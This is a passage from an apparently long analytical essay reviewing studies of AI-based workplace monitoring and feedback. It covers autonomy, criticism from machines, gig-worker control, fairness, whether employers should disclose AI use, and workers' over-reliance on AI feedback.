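*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments. In one, 157 students joined video calls to think up ideas for a theme park, and were told that either a research assistant or an AI would monitor them. The "AI" was an account the researchers controlled. Three minutes in, every group was told that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone on one part of the park. Students told that an AI was monitoring them came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for the others, and 31% of them criticised the monitoring afterwards, compared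 with 7%.

The research assistant had spoken the message while the AI sent text, which might have explained the difference. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people, using written messages in both conditions. The AI group again produced fewer ideas (6.2 compared with 7.7) and felt less autonomous, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Lower autonomy accounted statistically for the extra criticism but not for the worse performance. Distraction or unease, for example, may have reduced the number of ideas, so the result doesn't show that people work worse because they feel less free.

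Raveendhran and Fast found the opposite preference in five experiments with 3,499 people. In the first, 117 students chose whether software or a human analyst would analyse the data from an app that tracked them during a test and sent them feedback. Nearly 80% chose the software. In another experiment, 215 business students considered two job offers from companies that tracked employees' social interactions with badges. They preferred the company where an algorithm controlled the badge, and expected to have more autonomy there and worry less about what others thought of them.

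One obvious explanation is the purpose of the monitoring. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre that analysed a sample of their calls, either to evaluate them or to give them developmental feedback. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,101 employed adults to imagine wearing a smart badge whose data would be used either for personnel decisions or only for their own development. The table compares the results, all on scales from 1 to 7.

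| Imagined situation | What people rated | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, to evaluate | Felt autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Calls, to develop | Felt autonomy | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Badge, for personnel decisions | Acceptance of tracking | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Badge, to develop | Acceptance of tracking | 3.28 | 2.81 |

In the call centre, the machine reduced autonomy only when the purpose was evaluation. When the purpose was developmental, autonomy was slightly higher with the machine, but the difference was not significant. This fits self-determination theory well. But people preferred the machine-read badge whatever its purpose, so purpose explains only part of the conflict.

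The studies also made different comparisons. In Raveendhran and Fast's "human" condition, a device still recorded everything and a person then looked at the data, so choosing the human added an observer without removing the machine. In the theme-park experiments, the research assistant replaced the machine. The participants there had also just received a criticism that some thought unfair, whereas most of Raveendhran and Fast's were deciding in advance what they would accept.

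The tasks may matter as well. Software can count how often a student switches screens, but judging whether a silent group is thinking or slacking requires some understanding of the situation. Dean (2024), in a Cornell University press release, quotes Zitek as saying that the problem arises when people feel an evaluation comes "straight from the data" and they can't add context. The setting alone does not explain the conflict. Raveendhran and Fast's last experiment also described a call centre with performance bonuses, and people still preferred a smartwatch whose data went to an algorithm, though the watch was optional.

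The most plausible reading is that people have separate fears of being embarrassed in front of a person and being misunderstood by a machine. A badge that records whom someone talks to at lunch mostly raises the fear of embarrassment, while an automatic verdict on a difficult phone call raises the fear of being misunderstood. None of these experiments varied both, so this remains a guess. The stakes were also low in all of them, because nobody could lose real pay or a job.

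Current language models could change the balance. Schlund and Zitek ran their experiments before ChatGPT came out, when people had less reason to think a machine could follow a conversation. A system that visibly understands context might seem less likely to misjudge people. But Raveendhran and Fast suggest that human-like features could make people worry about a machine's judgement too. A model that remarks on an adviser's tone in fluent sentences may feel much more like a boss than a step counter does.

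Employers may be paying too much attention to the choice between machine and person. In another of Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, whether people were monitored mattered much more than who or what monitored them. With no monitoring, 82% liked their imagined job, compared with 47% with an algorithm and about 41% with a human analyst. In the call-centre experiment, switching the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to development raised autonomy by 0.69 points, about twice the difference between machine and person when the purpose was evaluation.

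### Criticism from a machine

Praise is easy to accept from anyone, so the source of feedback should matter most when the feedback is negative. Bernstein and Li describe a 1988 field study in which staff who processed magazine subscriptions trusted the same feedback more, and performed better, when it came from a computer rather than a supervisor.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement*, tested this in China with invented criticism. They first asked 128 people to imagine selling by phone and told them that their work was below the departmental average. Those who heard this from an AI reported a stronger desire to improve than those who heard it from a sales manager (5.49 versus 4.94 on a seven-point scale).

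In the next experiment, 160 employees did a short task and were then told they were in the bottom 20%, however well they had done. Half had forecast a product's sales, which has a checkable answer, and half had written about how to resolve a conflict between colleagues, which takes more personal judgement. The AI's criticism motivated people more than the human assessor's after the forecast (5.71 compared with 4.60), but less after the conflict task (5.63 compared with 6.13).

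Motivation after the AI's criticism was nearly the same for both tasks, so the results don't show that people reject an AI's opinion on subjective matters. The response to the human's criticism differed between tasks, and people seem to have discounted the human's verdict on a sales forecast. A third experiment suggests a reason, as people were more motivated when they attributed the bad result to themselves than when they blamed something external.

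The practical lesson would be to let software deliver criticism about facts, such as a wrong fee, and let a manager deliver criticism about empathy, but the evidence for this is thin. Both experiments measured people's stated desire to improve minutes after the criticism, not whether they later improved. Neither had a group without feedback, so they can't show whether a bare ranking raised or lowered motivation, though feedback intervention theory gives some reason to expect that motivation fell.

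People also expect negative feedback from an AI to provoke different emotions than the same feedback from a manager. In *Shame or Anger?*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 265 Chinese employees to read about a worker who received negative feedback from either a team leader or an AI system, and then to rate how he would feel. On a five-point scale, they expected more shame after the leader's feedback (3.57 compared with 2.88, $d$ about 0.89) and slightly more anger after the AI's (2.25 compared with 2.05, $d$ about 0.27). These ratings are predictions of someone else's feelings, made by people who had not received the feedback themselves.

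Liao and colleagues also surveyed 659 employees at nine companies about job crafting, the changes people make to their own jobs on their own initiative. Criticism from leaders was linked to shame, which was linked to efforts to learn and take on new projects. Criticism from AI was linked to anger, which was linked to attempts to avoid strain and demanding work. The researchers therefore suggest that leaders deliver criticism in person when the aim is to help employees develop.

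That goes further than the survey can support. Shame correlated at 0.86 with constructive job crafting, and anger at 0.88 with defensive job crafting. Correlations this strong between a feeling and a behaviour are hard to believe, and one likely cause is that people answered questions on the same form in a similar way. The finding also fits poorly with feedback intervention theory, in which shame is close to a textbook case of attention turning to the self. A manager who shamed people because of this study would be taking a large risk on weak evidence.

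### Gig workers and unclear rules

Drivers and couriers who get their jobs through apps may have software assigning their work, judging it and adjusting their pay all day, whereas people in an experiment can forget a bad score by the evening. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 464 such workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel logistics in India to find out whether supportive practices, such as training, fair pay and clear feedback, still help when an algorithm is in control.

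Workers with more supportive platforms reported greater wellbeing at every level of algorithmic control. The link between support and performance was weakest when control was moderate, and stronger when it was light or heavy. Arunkumar and colleagues call this moderate range the "murky middle". They argue that motivated workers can use their own judgement under light control, and that workers under heavy control with clear rules at least know what the system rewards. Moderate control, in their view, limits workers' choices without making clear what the system rewards.

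Clarity is a plausible explanation for the curve. A driver who knows she must accept 80% of rides to keep a discount can plan her week around that figure. Dora Manriquez, the driver from the first section, has to guess because she can't see how her scores work. But the survey's scale mostly measured how intense algorithmic control was, not how clear it was, so this explanation is largely an interpretation of the curve. The workers also rated their own performance, at a single point in time. Different platforms may attract different people, which could produce the same curve.

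Clarity may help people perform under control, but it doesn't give them back any discretion, since a courier whose route is fully explained still has to follow it.

### Freedom and arbitrary power

Some philosophers would say that an adviser could be less free under automated feedback than she was before it, even if her performance improves, she says she is motivated, and her scores have never harmed her.

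The argument comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom requires more than an absence of interference. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes still isn't free, because the master could stop him at any moment without answering to anyone. Pettit calls living under such arbitrary power "domination".

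Automated feedback can reduce workers' freedom when an employer uses the scores to decide pay, hours or dismissal. If a worker can't learn why she scored badly, and nobody is accountable for the score, she has no way to make the employer consider her interests. She then depends on the employer's goodwill, even in a year when all her scores are high. Better performance does not make up for this loss of freedom. A raise might compensate her enough to accept the loss, but it would not restore her freedom.

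Software probably can't dominate anybody, because it has no will of its own, but the employer who chose it can. Automation may also make it harder to hold the employer accountable, because the manager can blame the system and the vendor can blame the manager's settings. In the OECD survey, managers' most common concern was unclear accountability for wrong decisions.

A more serious reply is that human bosses can be just as arbitrary. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that many American employers already hold sweeping and largely unaccountable power over workers. A supervisor can mark someone down over a grudge or a bad morning and never have to explain it. At GasCo, some mechanics said that certain supervisors played favourites, and one person described the scorecard as "a reality check that I can trust". For workers under a boss like that, a published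 rubric that applies to everyone might reduce domination.

This reply shows that a machine isn't always worse than a manager, but not that automation is harmless. A system can treat all workers alike without being accountable to them. An adviser can also argue with a supervisor, complain to his boss or ask to change teams, though he may hold it against her. If one system scores the whole firm, changing teams no longer helps, and if most firms in the industry buy the same system, changing jobs may not help much either.

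Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reject Pettit's starting point and think that someone's power over a person reduces that person's freedom only to the extent that the holder is likely to use it. On this view, if an employer is almost certain never to misuse its scores, the adviser has lost almost no freedom. This seems to understate the risk in workplaces, where employers can easily find new uses for stored scores. But it is a useful check on the argument from domination, which alone gives little guidance on how to rank a remote risk against a daily one.

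On either view, a driver has reason to object when her benefits depend on a score whose rules she can't find out. She would have the same complaint about a human dispatcher who kept the scores in a notebook and refused to show her.

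## Trust, fairness and whether to disclose the AI

A driver who can't find out how her score works has little basis for deciding whether to trust it. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something that could let her down. A scoring system is trustworthy if its verdicts are usually right and the employer uses them only as promised. Workers can trust an untrustworthy system because its feedback is well written, or distrust a trustworthy one because the previous one was bad.

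Compliance is different from both. An adviser whose bonus depends on mentioning the fee in the first minute will probably mention it, even if she thinks the rule is foolish. So a manager who sees staff following a new system's advice learns very little about whether they trust it.

### Trust that matches reliability

More trust in a system is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a paper on AI use in Denmark and Romania, calls trust "calibrated" when it matches what AI can reliably do. Suppose a system is right about fees 98% of the time and about empathy 70% of the time. An adviser who accepts every verdict trusts it too much on empathy, and one who ignores it loses good advice on fees.

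Getting the overall level of trust right isn't enough. If 80% of the verdicts are correct and an adviser accepts a random 80% of them, the chance that she makes the right choice about any one verdict is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

or 68%. She would do better by accepting everything, which would make her right 80% of the time. To beat that, she has to know which verdicts to doubt, so she needs the reasons for a score and the part of the call it refers to.

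Most new employees at Omega Corp, the Asian debt collector, recognized good feedback even when they were told it came from an AI. From the survey after the experiment, Tong and colleagues estimate that feedback produced by the AI raised employees' trust in its quality by 4.7 points, while labeling feedback as AI-produced lowered it by 0.8. The real source therefore mattered about six times as much as the stated one. Tong and colleagues describe the reaction to the label as a psychological bias, and a harmful one, since the AI's feedback was more detailed.

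### Scored calls in British call centres

Omega Corp's employees could at least read the advice and judge whether it made sense. Agents in some British call centres get a score that affects their pay but can't see how the system reached it. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) describes a survey and interviews in the telecoms and finance sectors.

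The survey of more than 700 workers from several call centres in November 2025 found that 81.3% of agents in the two sectors worked under constant voice recording. Pannini and Benassi say that this typically includes sentiment analysis. The percentage only measures recording, so the share of agents whose tone the software scores may be lower.

In the interviews, union representatives from eight call centres said that sentiment-related measures could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. For an agent who earns £25,000, a tenth of it variable, that would be up to £1,000 a year, or 4% of her pay. The 40% is a reported maximum, so it doesn't show what a typical agent gains or loses. It is still a lot of money to tie to a measure that predicted customers' own ratings poorly in Potteiger's test.

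Some workers had reported unexplained drops in their scores since the software was introduced. Managers and outside developers usually assured staff that it analysed only the technical content of a call. Many of the representatives doubted this, suspecting that it also assessed tone and might penalise certain accents or disadvantage neurodiverse employees. Many managers also seemed to have a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked, which made their assurances less credible.

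In some of the call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while in others they struggle to get a review. Workers appeared to feel less negative about the tools where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct mistakes. This comparison covers a few workplaces and relies mostly on union representatives, who probably hear more from unhappy members than from satisfied ones. Employers that allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways. But the chance to correct a wrong score probably makes some difference to how people feel about it.

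The Communication Workers Union, which represents many British telecoms workers, surveyed its members in telecoms and financial services in 2024. According to CWU's *T&FS*, 80% did not trust technological advances in their workplaces and 87% did not know what data their employer collected about them. The union has an interest in these results because it uses them to argue for a bigger role. The survey also found that 95% had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked, so few can have based their distrust on examining the technology closely. Their distrust can still be reasonable, because people who don't know what their employer records about them have good reason to be careful.

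### Consistent but reductive

The complaints in the British study were about consultation as well as wrong scores. Representatives said that employers had often consulted them only after deciding to adopt the software, which left them little chance to influence how it would affect pay or discipline.

Psychologists use the term procedural fairness for the fairness of how a decision is made, as opposed to the fairness of its result. Whether an adviser gets a low score or a bonus doesn't determine whether the process was fair. Consistency means applying the same standards to everyone, and accuracy means relying on correct and sufficient information. People also want a voice, which is the chance to give their side and challenge a mistake, and respect, which includes an honest explanation.

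Consistency is the best argument for automated scoring, despite the unstable verdicts described earlier. Yet people can accept that a system treats everyone alike and still think it unfair. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon trace this reaction to a belief that algorithms reduce people to what can be counted and ignore context. They call this "algorithmic reductionism".

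A system that fails any call with more than ten seconds of silence would treat an adviser who left to get coffee the same as one who waited while a widow cried. A supervisor would probably make an exception for the second adviser, which a perfectly consistent rule doesn't allow. Defenders of the rule can reply that exceptions allow favouritism, because a supervisor who excuses one person's silence may not excuse the next person's. An employer can keep some of the consistency and some of the flexibility by applying the same rule to everyone and letting anyone explain why it misjudged a call.

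People may feel less respected when feedback is automated. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes five experiments in which people felt they had lower status under an algorithm than under a human manager, and took algorithmic management as a sign that their work was simple. Some of them had received live instructions and feedback from a manager based on GPT-3, an early language model, so people might react less strongly to better models. But better writing won't help if what insults people is that their employer chose not to assign a person.

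The same review describes an experiment on Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, in which workers under AI and human management did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to work again. In the accompanying survey, though, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. They may dislike the idea of AI management more than the experience of it. Another possible explanation is that people doing short tasks for strangers expect little from a manager, and that someone who had lost a good boss would notice the difference.

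### Who expects a machine to be fairer

An AI evaluator may be an improvement for workers who expect a manager to be biased against them. Ashley Sauciuc, Jason Brown and Joseph Burke of Indiana University's Kelley School of Business tested this in two experiments.

In the first, 700 people imagined moving to a firm that would pay them $10,000 less in salary but up to $20,000 more in performance bonuses. Some read that a senior manager might conduct their annual review, and others read that an AI system might. The move pays off only if the bonus is more than half the maximum, so the choice depends heavily on how people expect the evaluator to treat them. People from underrepresented minority groups and other participants differed in how attractive they found the firm when the evaluator was a manager, but not when it was an AI.

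The second experiment, with 539 participant observations, examined effort and retention. Members of underrepresented groups put in more effort when an AI evaluated them than when a manager did. According to the school's summary, white men showed the opposite pattern, but it also quotes Brown as saying the researchers found "little difference for more traditional employees". The increase among underrepresented groups is therefore the more reliable result, and the size of any decrease among white men is unclear.

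Burke attributes the differences to the bias people expected. Participants of all backgrounds tended to believe AI was less biased than managers. The experiments did not test whether this belief was true, and the researchers assumed that a firm would set up its system well enough to minimise bias. The call-grading models described earlier sometimes gave different verdicts when only the agent's name changed, so an employee could work harder for an AI evaluator and still get an unfair score. If she found out, she would have reason to trust both the system and her employer less than if the employer had never promised neutrality.

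The researchers plan a field study to see whether the same thing happens in real jobs. Until then, the experiments are mainly a reason not to assume that all workers prefer a human judge, since that preference depends partly on how human judges have treated them.

### The case for hiding the AI

The AI label lowered collections at Omega Corp, so hiding the AI may raise performance, and an employer might be tempted to leave the label off. But workers may have a right to know who judges them, and if they discover the AI later, the employer may lose more trust than the secrecy preserved.

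The evidence is mixed on whether hiding the AI raises performance. Evidence from Omega Corp suggests that it does. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment with a real work task, in which people produced more when they knew that an AI rather than humans would judge them. For a given quantity, however, the quality was lower, whether people or language models graded it. Participants were also more likely to use outside tools such as language models, though this did not seem to explain the results. They may have assumed that a machine would reward volume. An employer that wanted volume could then gain by disclosing the AI. One that cared about quality would have a reason to hide it, though explaining what the AI looks for would be better.

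Workers' claim to know whether software scored them is easier to defend. An adviser who knows that software scored her call can check whether it misheard her accent, whereas if a manager scored it, she might wonder whether an old quarrel affected the score. She needs this information to judge how far to trust a score and to challenge it. She also has a more basic complaint if her employer lies to her. An email that names a manager who never heard the call is false, while an unsigned email from "the quality control department" omits who or what scored it. Omega Corp sent false emails to about half the employees in its experiment. Laws in some places also require employers to inform workers, which a later section covers.

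Tong and colleagues accept that employees have a right to know, but they describe the harm from disclosure as a "deadweight loss" that benefits nobody. They overlook what employees can do with the information. Even at Omega Corp, where the AI rarely made mistakes, knowing about it could have helped an employee decide whether to stay in the job or learn another skill.

### When people find out

Several experiments support the claim that discovery is worse than disclosure, though none followed a real workforce after it discovered its employer's hidden AI use. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people judge supervisors, professors, investment funds and others that have used AI. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed their AI use less than those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that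 students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested the timing of disclosure on 1,500 American adults in December 2024. Participants read four posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Some saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the posts, while others were told that AI had generated them only after reading all four. As far as the researchers knew, AI had played no part in the posts, so differences in writing quality can't explain the results.

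People who learned about the AI late lost more trust in the CDC than people who were told at the start, and they saw the agency as less transparent. But people who were told at the start found its messages less credible and learned 17% less from them. An employer faces a similar trade-off, because disclosing the AI could make feedback less instructive, while not disclosing it could later weaken trust in the firm. A public health post is a poor substitute for a performance review, though, because readers can forget about the CDC while an adviser has to keep working for the people who misled her.

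A rough calculation shows how large the later loss can be before concealment stops paying. If the employer gains $g$ in each month that the secret holds, and the chance of discovery each month is $p$, the secret lasts $1/p$ months on average. Concealment then pays only if

$$\frac{g}{p} > L$$

where $L$ is the total cost of being found out. At Omega Corp, naming a manager as the source of the AI's feedback was worth about 6% of monthly collections. With a 5% chance of discovery each month, a figure chosen only for illustration, the secret would last 20 months on average and bring in 1.2 months' worth of collections. A wave of resignations could easily cost more than that.

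The experiment also made the secret unusually easy to keep. It lasted a month, neither employees nor managers knew the true source of the feedback, and company policy forbade them to share feedback with colleagues. In normal use, managers would know they hadn't written the emails, and one of them would eventually tell somebody.

### Would workers benefit from the deception?

A more generous argument for concealing the AI is that it benefits the workers themselves. At Omega Corp, employees who thought a manager had written their feedback corrected more mistakes and worried less about being replaced. If the deception teaches people a skill and spares them a groundless fear, it isn't immediately clear how it harms them.

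But the fear may have some basis. Tong and colleagues note that Omega Corp used the AI to help employees rather than replace them, but they also cite a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering replacing agents with AI. A 20-year-old who doesn't know how much of her department's work a machine can already do may put off looking for a safer job. The benefits to her are also less certain than the argument suggests. The experiment measured money collected for the company, and better skills help her only if they lead to higher pay, a permanent contract or a better job elsewhere.

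An employer could test the argument by asking staff to consent in advance to a two-month trial. Some of their feedback would come from AI and some from managers, without labels, and the employer would reveal the sources afterwards. Patients in drug trials agree to something similar. If workers accept, the employer gets most of the benefit without lying. If they refuse, it can hardly claim that they would want to be deceived. This seems to defeat the argument for permanent concealment, but it still allows a short trial that people have agreed to.

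Tong and colleagues suggest explaining what the AI does, supporting retraining, and having managers pass on the AI's feedback. Passing it on is honest only if the manager says that an AI did the analysis. Otherwise the employee is still deceived, because she believes her manager listened to her calls.

### What to put on the label

How people react also depends on what the label implies about the manager. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine getting a performance review from a supervisor. Everyone read the same text, which praised the employee for meeting deadlines and suggested paying more attention to communication. The only difference was how the supervisor had supposedly produced it. The table shows average answers on 1-to-7 scales.

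| Reaction | Supervisor wrote it | Supervisor wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, supervisor approved it | AI wrote it, supervisor changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Likelihood of asking the supervisor for help | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Effect on relationship with supervisor | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |
| Effect on work motivation | 4.79 | 4.68 | 4.30 | 3.66 |
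| Effect on performance | 5.19 | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.29 |
| Rumination during the day | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.20 | 3.45 |

For the three "effect" questions, 4 means no change. People who read that AI had written the whole review expected it to harm their motivation and their relationship with the supervisor, but to improve their performance slightly. The label did not significantly change how much people expected to dwell on the feedback.

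Feedback that a supervisor wrote and AI refined did not differ significantly from purely human feedback on any measure. People may still see the two differently, because average reactions to the AI-refined feedback were slightly less favourable on everything except rumination, and with groups of 42 and 50 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. When AI wrote the review and the supervisor approved it, people reacted significantly better than they did to AI alone, but only on measures of their relationship with the supervisor, such as asking for help.

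In the AI-only scenario, a supervisor passes on a machine's text without changing a word. Some of the bad reaction may therefore be to the supervisor's lack of effort rather than to AI. An adviser who gets daily feedback from a system that everyone knows is automatic has less reason to feel neglected, so the results apply better to annual reviews than to call scoring.

Participants were also predicting how they would react to an imaginary boss, and the researchers had recruited them mostly through social media and personal contacts. Only 64% correctly identified how the supervisor had produced the feedback. The differences were generally larger among that group, which suggests that the main figures understate the effect of a label people notice. But Marót and colleagues warn that such a prominent label may produce larger effects than would occur in real workplaces.

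An employer can't remove the trust penalty just by wording the label gently. Schilke and Reimann tried saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed the output, and trust still fell. Extra detail doesn't necessarily help either. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), a study of 40 news readers, found that detailed notes about AI use lowered trust, while one-line notes did not. Both kinds led people to check sources more often. Checking is sensible for news, and probably for performance scores, so a label that prompts workers to check a doubtful verdict may be useful even if they then report less trust.

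Not disclosing AI use is also risky once people know that managers use AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study of research abstracts in which readers without a label speculated about whether AI had written the text, and a label settled their suspicions and raised perceived trustworthiness. Long and colleagues found no such suspicion among people reading unlabelled health posts. A worker who suddenly gets five polished paragraphs from a manager who used to write two lines is probably more like the readers of the abstracts.

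### Is the aversion fading?

Aversion to AI feedback could fade as people get used to it, much as they have accepted computer weather forecasts, but the evidence doesn't yet show this. Omega Corp ran its experiment before chatbots became common, and Marót and colleagues still found a clear preference for human feedback in 2025. These studies can't show whether the aversion has grown or shrunk, because the first measured debt collection in Asia and the second measured imagined reactions in Hungary.

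Comparisons of people with different attitudes hint that discomfort with AI is not the main cause of these reactions. In *The transparency dilemma*, people who liked technology and thought AI accurate still lost trust, though less than others did. Reimann told Ober that the loss persisted even among frequent users who knew AI well. In the Hungarian study, anxiety about AI was linked to more rumination but to none of the other reactions. If discomfort were the main cause, anxious people should have reacted worse on all of them. In an article on a University of Arizona website, Schilke and Reimann write that it is unclear whether the trust penalty will fade, and suggest that a workplace where AI use is normal and accepted could soften it.

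The reasons for the aversion will probably change differently over time. Doubts about quality should shrink as systems improve and workers see good advice, as Omega Corp's employees did within a month. Fear of replacement could grow as systems improve, because a system that can explain exactly how to handle a call is closer to handling it alone. The feeling that a manager hasn't bothered to read one's work depends little on the AI's quality, though a better model may make it worse by giving the manager less reason to read the work. Researchers could separate the reasons by repeating the same experiment every year and asking about each one, since a single question about trust in AI would mix them together.

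## Over-reliance on AI feedback

Workers who have grown used to AI feedback can over-rely on it, which means following the system's output when it is wrong and they could have known better. Workers who distrust the feedback may make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, by rejecting output that is right. The table applies both terms to a comment on an adviser's phone call.

| | Adviser follows the comment | Adviser ignores the comment |
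|---|---|---|
| Comment is right | Appropriate reliance: she starts explaining the fee earlier, as she should | Under-reliance: she keeps explaining it too late |
| Comment is wrong | Over-reliance: she drops a caution that clients need | Appropriate self-reliance: she keeps the caution |

If the system gives a new adviser the wrong deadline and she can't look it up, she has received bad feedback, but she isn't over-relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a strict measure that counts over-reliance only when someone's first answer was right and they switched to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. To use this measure, an employer would have to record what the adviser thought of her call before she saw the score.

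### Why agreement rates mislead

A firm whose advisers follow 70% of the AI's comments shouldn't take this as a sign of healthy trust. Suppose two advisers each receive 100 comments, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong.

| | Right comments followed | Wrong comments followed | All comments followed | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 66 of 70 | 4 of 30 | 70% | 13% |
| Adviser B | 42 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 70% | 93% |

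Let $a$ be the share of comments that are right, $r$ the share of right comments that an adviser follows, and $w$ the share of wrong comments that she follows. Her overall rate is

$$F = a\,r + (1 - a)\,w$$

Even a firm that knows both $F$ and $a$ can't calculate $w$, because it has one equation with two unknowns. In this example, an overall rate of 70% fits any over-reliance rate from 0 to 100%. To find $w$, someone has to check a sample of the comments and see what the adviser did with the wrong ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly argues that research counting how often people switch to an AI's answer describes their reliance but not whether it was appropriate.

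### How people come to depend on feedback

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough critical thought. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, links it to a belief that the system is better at the task than the person. That belief may be correct on average, which makes it hard to set aside in a case where the system is wrong.

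Checking also takes time. Suppose that a comment is wrong with probability $p$, that checking it takes $c$ minutes, and that following a wrong comment costs the adviser $L$ minutes of trouble later. Checking saves her time only if

$$pL > c$$

If 5% of comments are wrong and she has to replay a nine-minute call to check one, checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than three hours of her time. Skipping the check is then often sensible, at least for her, since the client bears much of the harm from bad advice. A link to the right moment in the recording might cut the check to 30 seconds and the threshold to ten minutes. A more accurate system raises the threshold again. If only 1% of comments are wrong, the nine-minute check is worthwhile only for mistakes that would waste more than 15 hours, so people with a very good system have little reason to practise catching its errors.

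Some workers follow feedback they know is wrong. If the AI gives a failing grade to any call in which an adviser says "usually", and failed calls reduce her bonus, she may stop saying it even though she knows the client needs the caution. Teaching her to doubt the AI would not help, because she already does. The employer has to correct the criterion or stop tying her bonus to it.

People can also lose the habit of judging their own work. *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* describes an experiment with 1,625 students in ten courses who reviewed one another's work. For four weeks, software prompted them to improve any review that seemed too vague or general. The researchers then removed the prompts for some students. According to the University of Virginia's summary of the same title, these students struggled to write reviews of the same quality on their own. The researchers concluded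 that students had tended to rely on the prompts instead of learning from them. This result is directly relevant to automated feedback at work because the software judged the students' writing and left the rewriting to them.

Strong performers may have more self-regulation to lose when AI gives them feedback. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a physics experiment with 121 students in which AI recommended either hints or worked answers. Among the top third of students, self-regulated learning, meaning how well students plan, monitor and adjust their own study, fell by 0.48 standard deviations with the hints and 0.97 with the answers. The other students showed no significant change. The top third was only 41 people, so these figures are rough.

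### What people do with wrong advice

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, some of them with suggestions from an AI. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more wrong decisions than a control group who saw none. Without the control group, the study would have exaggerated over-reliance by counting mistakes people would have made anyway. Tutors generally resisted wrong suggestions better than the public did, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting any text. This is somewhat worrying because feedback from language models nearly always comes with fluent reasons.

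*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during quizzes. When ChatGPT's advice was both incorrect and irrelevant, students followed it to a wrong answer in 13 conversations; in nine others, they ignored it and answered correctly. Students therefore followed the bad advice in 59% of these 22 conversations, but the sample is tiny and excludes students who rejected the advice and still got the question wrong.

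The paper concludes that the students did not over-rely on AI, partly because in 46 conversations they ignored correct suggestions and answered wrongly. In another 46, they followed advice that was correct but irrelevant and also answered wrongly. Adding the 13 cases of incorrect advice gives 59 conversations in which following the AI went badly, so the conclusion depends on whether irrelevant advice counts as bad advice. In another 66 conversations, students followed good advice and still failed, which is neither over-reliance nor under-reliance.

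Under-reliance can easily be the bigger problem when advice is optional. In *AI assistance in peer feedback provision*, only 9% of AI suggestions led students to revise their comments on each other's work. Less accurate suggestions were more likely to prompt a revision, possibly because they seemed to need correcting.

Some measures reduce over-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think before accepting an AI's plan and draft for an office task. People who got a prompt about the plan's assumptions had the lowest rate of over-reliance, while people who got a "what if" prompt had the highest. The difference was significant but fairly small. Employers therefore can't assume that every prompt to stop and think will help.

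Showing people evidence seems to reduce over-reliance more than giving them explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people trust wrong suggestions as well as right ones, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. For an adviser whose call is being assessed, the closest equivalent to a source is the passage of the call that the verdict is based on.

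People can also learn from experience how far to rely on a system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds when they learned the correct answers. People may rarely learn the correct answers outside the laboratory, since they mostly ask a model about things they don't know. An adviser can check a comment about fees against the price list, so she may learn how far to trust the system on fees, but she has no such reference for checking a score for empathy.

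### Evidence that AI erodes skill

Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work instead. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

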